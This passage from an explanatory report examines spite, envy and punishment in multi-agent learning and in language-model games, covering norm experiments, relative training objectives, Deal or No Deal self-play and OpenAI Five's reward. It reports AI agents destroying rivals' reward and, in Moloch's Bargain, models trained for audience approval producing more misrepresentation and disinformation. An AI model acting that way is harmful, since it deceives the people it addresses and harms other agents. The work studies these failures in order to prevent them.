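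To rule out profitable fines altogether, the designer must cap the total envy penalty at the reward an agent gives up to impose a fine. If the penalty applies at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted sum of future penalties can reach 100 times the per-step cap, so if imposing a fine takes 1 unit of reward, the cap must be 0.01 per step. Envy would then hardly affect behaviour, and the designer might as well drop it.

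Removing the destructive actions works in Take apples, which has only one. In Harvest, it would mean removing the fining beam, which envious agents used to protect the orchard. Removing every means of harm is also hard, because agents need some harmful actions for other purposes. An envious agent in Harvest could strip the patch where a richer agent collects apples. In Cleanup, it could stop cleaning the river, which would deprive richer agents of apples without reducing its own reward if it wasn't eating any.

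## Fines in shared-resource games: enforcing a norm or doing harm

The fining beam in Harvest protected the orchard, but the agents that used it most were reacting to earning less than others rather than to damage to the orchard. A fine is a sanction if it punishes a breach of a norm and can deter further breaches. Even then, the norm may be pointless or harmful, as two experiments with trained agents show.

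### A taboo on a harmless berry

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, trained agents to gather berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. Berries are plentiful, so no agent gains by driving others away. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent starts to get only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many others, so it is hard to learn which one reduced its reward.

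Each agent also has a punishing beam. When it hits another agent, the firing agent loses 20 points and the target loses 35. An agent that eats a taboo colour gets a mark that only the other agents can see. Hitting a marked agent removes the mark and earns the firing agent a bounty of 35, for a net gain of 15. The group still loses 20 points from each such hit, and 55 when the target is unmarked.

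The researchers trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played in each 1,000-step episode. Five populations had no taboo, 15 had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and 15 had taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

Agents with a taboo learned to avoid the poison, while agents without one never did. After the early stages of training, the agents with a taboo also earned more in total, even after subtracting the fines. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, populations that also had the pointless second taboo earned more than those with one taboo in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth is not statistically significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

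The payoffs help explain the order in which agents learned to punish and to comply. If a target is marked with probability p, hitting it earns 15p − 20(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 57%. Agents therefore soon stopped firing at random, then got better at hitting marked agents. Eating a harmless taboo berry earns 4 points but risks losing 35, so avoiding it is worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is above about 11%. Agents began avoiding taboo berries only after others had become good at punishing. Chasing a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so the second taboo gave agents more practice at enforcing both.

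Köster and colleagues tested what individual agents had learned by freezing them at 20 points in training and putting each one in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with two taboos hit the marked agent sooner and avoided the poisonous berry more. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in this test early in training approached the poisonous berry less later on (a correlation of −0.86). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could be due to chance.

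An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), also reports that some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into firing at unmarked agents, while populations with two taboos did not.

The pointless taboo helped the group only by speeding up learning. Its advantage in total reward disappeared later in training, and every fine for eating the harmless berry still punished an agent that had hurt nobody. The researchers also set both the rules and the bounty for punishing violators. Agents that punish for a bounty have no incentive to deter violations, since they earn it only while others keep breaking the rules.

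### Norms learned from other agents' fines

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, left the rule for the agents to develop. Every agent has access to a public record of the occasions when one agent could have zapped another. The record includes what the agent with the beam saw and whether it fired. Each agent uses it to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. The agent's intrinsic reward is then:

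- +α if it zaps when the classifier predicts punishment
- −β if it zaps when the classifier predicts no punishment
- 0 if it does not zap

An agent therefore gains by punishing what the group already punishes, whether or not the behaviour harms anyone.

In Allelopathic Harvest, one of the two games, 16 agents share 384 berry sites and can replant any of them in red, green or blue. Each site produces berries faster when more sites share its colour. A berry is worth 1 point, except that half of the agents get 2 for red and the other half get 2 for green. All the agents would gain from planting a single colour, but the two halves prefer different colours, and each agent has an incentive to eat rather than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and tend to turn grey after eating, which makes free-riders visible. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where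 agents need to concentrate on removing one kind.

A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and temporarily removes it from the game.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the Cleanup version 10 times. Agents with the classifier coordinated better and earned more than ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties from zaps. They zapped about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, where a zap that agreed with the classifier earned the same reward as an apple. The researchers conclude that the improvement came from a change in how agents used zaps rather than from less zapping.

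Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early in training and zap free-riders, their classifiers learn to approve of planting blue, and the pattern sustains itself. The growth rule gives a rough idea of what this norm costs. Suppose the agents eat berries as fast as they grow and share them equally, and set total growth in an evenly mixed field to 1:

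| Field | Total growth | Reward to agents preferring red | Reward to agents preferring green |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of each colour | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All red | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Everyone does better under a norm of planting blue than without coordination. A norm of planting red would double the reward for half of the group at no loss to the rest. But an agent that starts planting red in a blue field slows growth for everyone, and others may zap it for planting the wrong colour.

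A harmful norm could also arise from ordinary aggression. Agents sometimes zap others to get at berries, and the classifiers learn from those zaps too. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the agents first learned a simple rule, perhaps to zap anyone who might compete for a visible berry. They warn that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

### People who fine cooperators

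People sometimes punish behaviour that helps their group. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a group project. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group received 1.6 in total. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed.

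In one condition, players could then fine one another anonymously, paying 1 token to take 3 from another player. Players everywhere commonly fined people who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, however, they imposed equally heavy fines on people who had contributed as much as they had or more. The researchers call this antisocial punishment.

The option to fine raised average contributions in Boston from 9.3 tokens to 18, but in Athens average contributions were 6.4 without it and 5.7 with it. Fines increased cooperation in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

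This correlation does not show whether low cooperation leads people to fine cooperators or results from it. In experiments that varied the share of cooperators directly, *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* found more antisocial punishment when cooperation was high, so fining cooperators may be what lowers cooperation in some cities. The damage also depends on the game. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) studied games in southern Europe, where fining cooperators is common, and found that punishment still increased contributions when the lowest contribution determined the group's outcome.

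Fehr–Schmidt envy doesn't explain why people fine those who contribute more than they do. All players receive the same return from the project, so someone who contributes 20 tokens earns 15 less than someone who contributes 5. Fining the larger contributor widens a gap that already favours the punisher.

Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely motive, because players who were fined in one round imposed more antisocial fines in the next. The punishers were anonymous, but a low contributor could guess that cooperators were responsible. Other possible motives include a desire for dominance, dislike of people who make others look bad, and an attempt to get contributors to give more.

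### Tests for deterrence and spite

Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, review evidence on whether people punish to change others' behaviour or to compete with them. Their approach suggests several tests for trained agents, each of which varies the situation:

| Situation | Deterrer | Spiteful agent | Envious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent breaks the rule but is poor, another obeys it and is rich | Fines the rule-breaker | May fine either | Fines the rich agent |
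| The target starts to comply | Stops | Continues | Continues while the target is ahead |
| It is the last round, or nobody will learn of the fine | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The offence becomes more serious | Increases the fine | Has no reason to change it | Changes it only if the target's lead changes |
| The fine takes only as much as it costs to impose | Continues if deterrence is worth the price | Continues only if it values the harm more than its own loss | Stops |

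People who cheat usually end up better off, so it takes care to tell whether others are punishing the violation or the payoff gap. *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2012) describes an experiment in which one player could steal from another. The victim always lost the same amount, but the thief could end up poorer than the victim, equal or richer. Victims punished theft only when the thief ended up richer than they did. By contrast, *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality* (Marczyk, 2017) reports that participants responded mainly to the infliction of costs and did not reliably punish inequality that arose without a cost to anybody.

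Some of this disagreement may come from differences between populations. In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, American players fined partners in response to both theft and being behind, but rarely fined a partner who had not stolen. Players in India fined such partners about ten times as often.

Checking whether fines stop when the target complies helps distinguish norm enforcement from harm only if the target can comply. If a rival has no opportunity to change its behaviour, continuing to fine it doesn't deter it, though it may still deter other agents.

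A fine in the last round cannot change what the target does later in the game, but other agents may see it and behave better elsewhere. Hiding the fine rules this out. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* describes an experiment in which the punisher knew whether the target would find out about the punishment. In the hidden version, the target could not infer it from the final payment either. According to Raihani and Bshary, people punish even when the target will not find out, and several studies found more punishment in the last round than in earlier ones.

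A fine deters an offence only if the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it exceeds what the offender gains. If an offence earns 10 points and one offender in four gets caught, the fine has to be above 40. An agent that fines to deter should therefore impose larger fines for offences that are more profitable or harder to detect, whereas a spiteful agent should cause as much harm as it considers worth the points it gives up, whatever the target did.

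We can distinguish deterrence from spite better by varying the target's loss from a fine while keeping the punisher's loss fixed than by varying the punisher's loss alone. Both a deterrer and a spiteful agent should fine less as their own loss from fining grows. But once a fine is large enough to deter, increasing the target's loss gives a deterrer no further reason to impose it, while making it more attractive to a spiteful agent. When the punisher loses as much as the target, a fine cannot close a gap or create a lead between them. Raihani and Bshary report that antisocial punishment is extremely rare under these conditions. In one prisoner's dilemma experiment they describe, cooperators continued to punish but defectors stopped.

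A vengeful agent is harder to identify than one with generalised spite, because it fines agents that broke the norm, may stop when they comply, and can match the fine to the offence. Its behaviour differs from a deterrer's mainly when nobody can learn from the fine.

### The envious agents in Harvest

In Harvest, envy and norm enforcement often lead to the same fines, because an agent that strips a patch soon earns more than the others. The same happens in the public goods game. Free-riders always earn more than contributors before any fines, so an envious player would fine only free-riders and appear to be enforcing the norm.

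The two motives lead to different behavior when an agent gets ahead without damaging anything. Suppose an agent trained with α = 5 and β = 0.05 has one rival ahead of it. At Harvest's rates, fining the rival brings the agent a net gain in shaped reward within a single step if the rival's fading reward total is ahead by about 1.3, slightly more than the value of an apple it has just eaten. A rival that picked carefully from a dense patch could easily be that far ahead. The envious agent would have no reason to fine a rival that destroyed a patch but still had less reward than it did.

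If the rival stopped overharvesting but stayed ahead, fining it would still benefit the agent. A fine would also benefit the agent on the last step, or if the rival couldn't notice it, because the agent's envy penalty falls as soon as the rival's reward does. The size of the benefit is affected by the rival's lead, not directly by how many apple patches the rival has destroyed.

The envious agent would differ most clearly from one that fines to deter if a fine took 1 point from the rival instead of 50. The envious agent would then have no reason to impose it, even if the fine could save the orchard.

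These predictions come from the reward formula, and a trained network may not always behave as the formula implies. In the button experiment, envious agents destroyed the apples of a neighbour who had broken no rule, which supports at least one of the predictions.

### Where the tests fail

A successful threat may never lead to a fine. If everyone complies because an agent would punish violations, its record looks the same as that of an agent that would never punish. To tell them apart, an observer has to stage a violation, as Köster and colleagues did by placing a marked agent in an otherwise empty room. A single staged violation still might not reveal how far the response would go. An observer would have to watch an agent using grim trigger for many rounds after one defection to see that its punishment never ends.

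The threat of a fine can also weaken when violations are rare. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training their classifiers after a fixed period, because otherwise the group's reward rose early and then fell. They suspect that some classifiers lost the ability to recognise violations once these became rare, which allowed violations to return. An absence of fines may therefore mean that deterrence is working, or that it has disappeared and no agent has exploited this yet.

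The opposite error is to mistake a habit of punishing for spite. Throughout training, Köster's agents received a bounty for firing at marked agents. Once frozen, they still fired at a marked agent in the test room, where no one could learn from it. This looks like spite by the standard of the last round or the hidden fine, but the agents had no chance to learn during the test that circumstances had changed. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell which round is the last cannot stop fining in it.

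Training the agent further under the new conditions can help, because a habit that no longer earns reward should fade unless the reward still favours harm. But this takes time, and the result reflects what the agent becomes after the extra training more than what motivated it at the start.

It is also difficult to prove that a harmful act brings no later benefit to the actor. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* notes this problem in research on animals, where apparently spiteful behaviour could bring an advantage later. In a simulation, however, researchers can rerun the same episode with and without the fine and compare what the punisher earns. If the fine brings no benefit, that would rule out successful deterrence in that environment, but the fine may still have been a failed attempt to deter.

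### Language models that can fine one another

Language models have started to play similar public goods games, usually without any training for them. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but that the models behaved less like people later. Costly punishment usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most, and the two models whose contributions did not change never punished.

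This pattern could arise because models fine the wrong players or because players respond to fines by giving less. The study supports the second explanation, though targeting may matter too. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model aimed its fines at low contributors, but the results were too mixed to show clearly that model size affected whom the agents punished.

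That study also tested for retaliation. Across model sizes, the correlation between fines received in one round and fines imposed in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. This suggests that revenge, the likely motive for much antisocial punishment among people, played little part. It does not show that the models were deterring free-riders, since an agent that fined at random would also produce a near-zero correlation. Calling the fine a "punishment" instead of a "deduction" did not reduce contributions.

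Even well-aimed fines raise the problem of who pays to impose them. Everyone in a group benefits when fines increase contributions, but only the punisher pays, so each agent would prefer that others do the punishing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let language models choose in each round between a group with sanctions and one without, and found that models trained to reason at length tended to become free-riders.

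Agents can also encourage cooperation without destroying reward. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to encourage cooperation among six language models. The two most effective were contracts that require one player to pay another if it takes a particular action, and a third party that chooses actions for players who delegate to it. A contract payment moves reward between players without changing the total. Players must also agree to the contract in advance, which makes it harder to use against a cooperator.

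## Language models bargaining for their own score, a joint score or a lead

An agent that gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 50 lowers its own score but improves its position relative to the rival. Whether an agent learns to do this depends on its training objective. An absolute objective rewards an agent for its own score, while a relative objective rewards it for its rank among the agents it plays with or its lead over them.

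Suppose an agent can choose between two outcomes:

| | Own points | Other's points | Total | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −4 | −3 | 5 |

An agent trained on its own points picks A, and one trained on its lead picks B. Both objectives have the form X + λY, where X is the agent's own points, Y is the other's points and λ is the weight on Y. A weight of 1 gives the joint score, 0 the agent's own score and −1 its lead. Option A is worth 3 + 3λ and option B is worth 1 − 4λ, so B is worth more when λ is below −2/7, or about −0.29. The ratio is 2 to 7 because an agent that picks B over A gives up 2 points to take 7 from the other. Giving up 1 point to fine the other 50 is worthwhile at any λ below −0.02.

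### What a lead does to a game

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) point out in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* that subtracting the opponent's payoff from a player's own turns any symmetric two-player game into a zero-sum one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both become worth 0, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets −4. The objective therefore no longer includes the 2 points that each player loses when both defect instead of cooperating.

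In the earlier market, where the price is 12 minus total output, firm 1's lead is

(12 − x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = (12x₁ − x₁²) − (12x₂ − x₂²)

Firm 1 controls only the first bracket on the right, which is largest when the firm makes 6 units, whatever firm 2 does. If both firms maximise their lead, they therefore make 12 units in total, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything, whereas two selfish firms earned 16 each.

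A relative objective also removes the protection that hidden preferences provided. The mildly spiteful firm that its rival didn't recognise earned only 15.56, but it also cut the rival's profit to 13.33. Selection on the lead would favour this firm even though its preference was hidden. This is the direct-proxy route to spite, and it is why Macé and colleagues want developers to select interacting models on absolute performance.

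### Why small groups reward harm most

With more than two players, a common relative score is the agent's own points minus the average of everyone else's:

rᵢ − (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

Taking h points from one rival raises this score by only h/(n − 1). If option B still costs the agent 2 points and one rival 7, choosing it over A changes the score as follows:

| Players | Change in relative score |
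|---|---|
| 2 | +5 |
| 3 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +0.33 |
| 5 | −0.25 |

Larger groups give no such protection when the harm falls on everybody. An agent that gave up 2 points to take 7 from every rival would gain 5 points on them in a group of any size, so adding players discourages fines more than it discourages ruining a shared resource. If agents are scored by rank and only the top one survives, harming the agent just ahead can decide the outcome even in a large group, while harming the last-placed agent achieves nothing.

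Biologists found the effect of group size before machine learning researchers did. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a rare mutant can't beat once everyone else uses it. The standard definition assumes an infinite population, in which harming one competitor leaves the average unchanged. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to finite populations and found that players using a stable strategy act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. This tendency is stronger in smaller populations. Schaffer calls the behaviour "spiteful", which here describes what a strategy does without implying a motive.

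Konrad and Morath (2011), in *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict*, write Schaffer's criterion as a player's own payoff minus the average of the others', the same score as above. They apply it to a contest between two teams, in which a team's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. With one player on each side and a prize of 100, selfish players would spend 25 each and expect to gain 25. The evolutionarily stable strategy is to spend 50, for an expected gain of zero. With ten players on each side and a prize of 100 for each member of the winning team, selfish players would spend 2.5 each, and the stable strategy is to spend 2.63.

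### Deal or No Deal under three objectives

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained a language model to maximize the joint score, its own score or its lead over the other player in the same bargaining game, Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items and can earn at most 10 points. After exchanging messages, each privately submits a list of the items it wants. Both players score if the two lists add up to the full set, and otherwise both get nothing.

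Suppose a deal would give one player 8 points and the other 6. If both players maximize the joint score, the deal is worth 14 to each. If each maximizes its own score, the deal is worth 8 to one and 6 to the other, and both should accept. If each maximizes its lead, the deal is worth 2 to the first player and −2 to the second, who would do better by submitting a list that doesn't match, giving up 6 points to deny its partner 8. With this last objective, only an even split is acceptable to both players, and it is worth no more to them than having no deal.

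The researchers used GPT-3.5 and a simple form of self-play:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games. Each game produces two records, one from each player's side.
2. The program calculates the average reward and keeps the records that beat it.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on those records, then repeat the process with the new model, for up to ten rounds.

| Training objective | λ | Score in self-play | Score with people |
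|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score | 1 | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Own score | 0 | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Lead | −1 | always averages 0 | almost no agreements |

The joint score counts both players' points, so 12.1 is about 6 points per player, barely more than the 5.8 from training on own score. Models trained on their own score lose little in this game because a failed deal hurts both sides. Training on the joint score did lead to less wasteful bargains. In self-play, 89.6% of games between models trained this way ended in a division that couldn't be improved for one player without hurting the other, compared with 46.0% for models trained on their own score.

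Most of the improvement came from learning to complete a game. Before training, only 6.8% of games ended in agreement, and the model often invented items or contradicted itself. After ten rounds of training, more than 90% ended in agreement under both objectives. Fine-tuning on games played by GPT-4 raised the joint score to 11.3 without any self-play. In games with people that ended in agreement, models trained to maximize their own score did not score higher as training went on. Liao and colleagues conclude that the models learned to follow the rules but showed little sign of becoming better negotiators.

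Training the models on their own score also did not make them less honest, although a player can gain by misstating what it values. The share of messages that misreported values, made impossible proposals or broke an agreement fell from 27% to 6%. This measure counts both lies and mistakes, so the drop may mostly reflect fewer mistakes.

### Why the failure under strict competition isn't evidence of spite

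Training on the lead increased agreements between copies of the model, but the improvement didn't carry over to other partners. Liao and colleagues ran 100 games against GPT-4 after each round and found no improvement. In preliminary trials with people, about 95% of games ended without an agreement.

The transcripts show that this record came from the model overfitting to its own copy, though a model playing to make its partner lose might produce the same one. The model had learned to submit the items its opponent should get instead of its own share. When both copies do this, the two lists still add up to the full set and the deal goes through. A person or GPT-4 submits its own share, so the lists clash and both players get nothing.

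The training data made this kind of accident likely. If agreements were as rare at the start as under the other two objectives, 500 games would have produced about 34 agreements, and at most one player in each could have come out ahead. Because there were so few positive examples, the researchers also included agreements that scored zero. The filter then favoured anything that led two copies of the model to agree, including an upside-down way of submitting lists.

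The experiment also involved only one game and one model, which is now several generations old. Two open-weight models, Mixtral and Llama 2, scored above zero too rarely in early trials to improve. A better test would start with a model that already bargains well, train it on each objective, and then offer it choices like A and B with unfamiliar partners. If a model trained to maximize its lead kept choosing B when only its own points counted, that would be some evidence of a lasting harm-seeking strategy.

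### Which training methods reward a lead

Developers often choose the best of several models. This comparison is harmless if each model takes the same test alone, because no model can lower another's score. Selection rewards a model for harming the others only when models can affect one another's scores.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues used population-based training to train 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a team video game. Each agent learned from an internal reward, which gave its own weights to the points for events such as capturing a flag. A slower process replaced agents whose teams won less often with altered copies of better agents and their internal rewards.

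This setup has the same two levels as indirect evolution, with wins in place of payoffs. A preference for events that hurt opponents can spread through the population if it helps an agent's team win. Hindering the other team is part of Capture the Flag, but the same selection rule would be more worrying in a bargaining game, where it could favour agents that give up points to widen a lead.

League training works in a similar way. AlphaStar, which Google DeepMind (2019) reported as ranking above 99.8% of active players of the strategy game StarCraft II, learned to maximise its win rate against a changing pool of opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that the main agents played more often against the opponents that beat them most. Other agents, called exploiters, trained specifically to beat the main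 agents or the whole league by finding their weaknesses, which helped the main agents become harder to exploit.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, has a name that suggests a relative objective. It usually isn't one. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

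advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The members of the group are separate attempts by one model. One attempt can't reduce another's reward, so the average is only a standard for judging which attempts went well. Suppose a model chooses between A and B four times, picking A three times and B once. If the reward is its own points, the rewards are 3, 3, 3 and 1, and training discourages B. If the reward is its lead, they are 0, 0, 0 and 5, and training encourages B. In both cases, comparing the attempts doesn't change which choice the reward favors.

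A designer could still accidentally turn the method into a relative objective. If the group consisted of the two players in one game, option A would give both players 3 points and an advantage of zero. Option B would give them 1 and −4, an average of −1.5, so the player that chose B would have a positive advantage. Training would then encourage players to harm each other even though each player's reward was its own points.

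### When changing the score makes no difference

In a constant-sum game, rewarding a player for its own points instead of its lead does not make it less competitive, because its lead rises exactly when its points do. The same is true with more than two players if each player's lead is measured against the average of the others. Rewarding AlphaStar for its own wins instead of its lead would have changed nothing, because each win was a loss for its opponent.

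To change the incentive, a designer has to change the game so that the players can gain or lose together. The change can be small. In Deal or No Deal, keeping the same items, messages and rules but scoring each player on its own points turns a strictly competitive game into one where both players gain from a deal.

### What competition teaches

Developers have good reason to keep zero-sum games, because an opponent that improves along with the learner provides an automatic curriculum of increasingly difficult play. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used this curriculum to teach language models to reason. A single model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, and received a reward only for the final result.

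The skills carried over to tests of mathematics and general reasoning unrelated to the games. Over eight such tests, the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7. A model that had already had extensive training in reasoning improved much less, from 60.4 to 61.8.

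The choice of training opponent seems to affect how much the model's reasoning improves. One copy trained against a slightly earlier version of itself and won just over half its games throughout. Another trained against a fixed opponent, a version of Google's Gemini, and went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less. Liu and colleagues think it had learned to exploit that opponent.

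Their study doesn't show that the games had to be zero-sum, because they left cooperative games to future work. They also didn't test whether the trained models had become more hostile or less willing to compromise. Competition may keep challenging a model for longer than cooperative self-play, because a stronger opponent makes a game harder, whereas a stronger partner usually makes it easier. A mixed-motive game scored on each player's own points might keep much of the challenge without rewarding harm for its own sake. Forethought has proposed comparing models trained only on zero-sum games with models trained on a mixture, which could test this, particularly if the comparison measured reasoning as well as spite.

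### Competing for an audience's approval

Competition can also lead models to harm people who aren't competing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty members of the public, who each chose the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. The variant of the method that gained the most approval on average also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

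Another language model then checked about a thousand new messages of each kind for harmful content. These are the percentages it flagged before and after training with the audience's comments:

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
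| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the originals in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

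The large relative increases that El and Zou report often come from low starting rates. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation, for example, amounts to about three extra pitches in a thousand. When the researchers described members of the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. A real audience might also check facts and punish false claims, which the simulated one had little means of doing.

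These models had no way to sabotage a rival. Both versions came from the same model, and an invented detail harmed the reader who believed it, not the competing message. El and Zou didn't train a comparison model on a non-competitive measure of approval, so their results can't separate the effect of rivalry from that of rewarding approval. A seller with no competitors would still gain from a false claim if it brought in more buyers, so switching from a relative to an absolute score would probably leave much of the problem unsolved.

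A prosocial reward could reduce misconduct by counting the audience's outcomes in the welfare sum. A pitch would then receive a lower reward if buyers ended up with something other than what they were promised. That requires measuring how buyers fare after the sale, which is harder than recording their initial choice between two pitches. El and Zou suggest checking for harmful content during training and suppressing it, but they note that individual checks can't cover every kind of misconduct.

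## OpenAI Five: reward shared within a team and set against the other team

A reward that counts other agents' outcomes has to specify which agents it counts. This choice mattered for OpenAI Five, a program that learned to play the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight to destroy each other's base. By the end of training, OpenAI Five's heroes shared their rewards completely within their own team and lost reward whenever the other team gained.

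### The team spirit formula

Each hero earns points for events that human players generally consider good, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold and 5 for winning the match, and loses 1 for dying. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, training then mixes a hero's own points, ρᵢ, with the average for its team:

(1 − τ)ρᵢ + τ · (own team's average)

OpenAI calls the weight τ "team spirit". At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own points, and at τ = 1 all five receive the team's average. A further step subtracts the other team's average, which gives

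rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τ · (own team's average) − (other team's average)

The order of the two steps makes no difference, because sharing points within a team leaves its average unchanged. With five heroes on each side, the formula gives every hero's points a weight in rᵢ:

| τ | Own points | Each teammate's points | Each opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | −0.2 |
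| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

At τ = 1, a hero gains as much from making an opponent lose a point as from helping a teammate gain one. Raising τ increases cooperation within the team but doesn't change the weight on opponents. At τ = 0.3, where the 2019 system started, making an opponent lose a point was worth over three times as much as helping a teammate gain one.

OpenAI (2018) says it used the subtraction "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations". Both teams earn points by collecting gold, so without the subtraction they might both have done well by leaving each other alone. The subtraction makes the ten heroes' rewards always add up to zero, so the teams cannot both gain from a truce. This suits Dota 2, where only one team can win. In a setting where both groups could prosper, the subtraction would leave out their shared gains, just as scoring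 individuals on their lead does.

The designers wanted τ to end at 1, but started lower because a hero that receives its teammates' points can't easily tell which of its actions helped. The 2018 version raised τ from 0 to 1, and the 2019 version from 0.3 to 1. When OpenAI retrained the system from scratch, it raised τ from 0.3 to 0.8, and the new version matched the original's skill before the planned increase to 1. In smaller tests, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest at first, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them.

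A professional commentator who played against an early version said it felt "like five selfless players". At the 2019 finals, OpenAI also let people play alongside the program, and one of them said a computer-controlled teammate "gave his life for me at some point". The program had trained only with copies of itself, so it helped whoever was on its team and would have tried to beat the same person on the other team.

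### One well, three welfare sums

An agent's welfare sum includes the rewards of every agent that counts in its objective. Agents outside the sum have a weight of zero, so harming them has no value in itself, but the agent will take from them whenever doing so benefits its group at all. If groups are ranked against each other, outsiders' rewards have a negative weight, and harming them can be worthwhile even when the agent's own group loses reward.

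Suppose two teams of two agents depend on one well. An agent on team A can share the well, or stand guard so that its teammate can draw most of the water. It can also stand guard and foul whatever its teammate can't carry. The first three columns of numbers are what the agents receive, and the last three are the possible sums:

| | Guard | Teammate | Team B | Own team | Both teams | Own team minus other |
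|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Stand guard | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Guard and foul | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Suppose two teams draw water from the same well. An agent that maximises the total reward of both teams shares the well. An agent that counts only its own team's reward keeps the other team away. An agent that also subtracts the other team's reward, as OpenAI Five does, keeps the other team away and pollutes the water, even though its own team would have more if it only guarded the well.

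A selfish agent in the same position would share, because standing guard reduces its own reward from 3 to 2. The agent here is willing to deprive the other team because it also values its teammate's reward.

If water were plentiful and nobody could use more than 3 units, standing guard would leave team A with 5 units instead of 6. An agent rewarded only for its own team's total would have no reason to guard. An agent whose reward subtracts the other team's total would still guard if that kept team B down to 2, because team A would lead by 3 instead of tying. Abundance therefore prevents the harm caused by agents that are indifferent to the other team, but agents rewarded for their lead can still gain by harming it.

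### Teams that are not direct rivals

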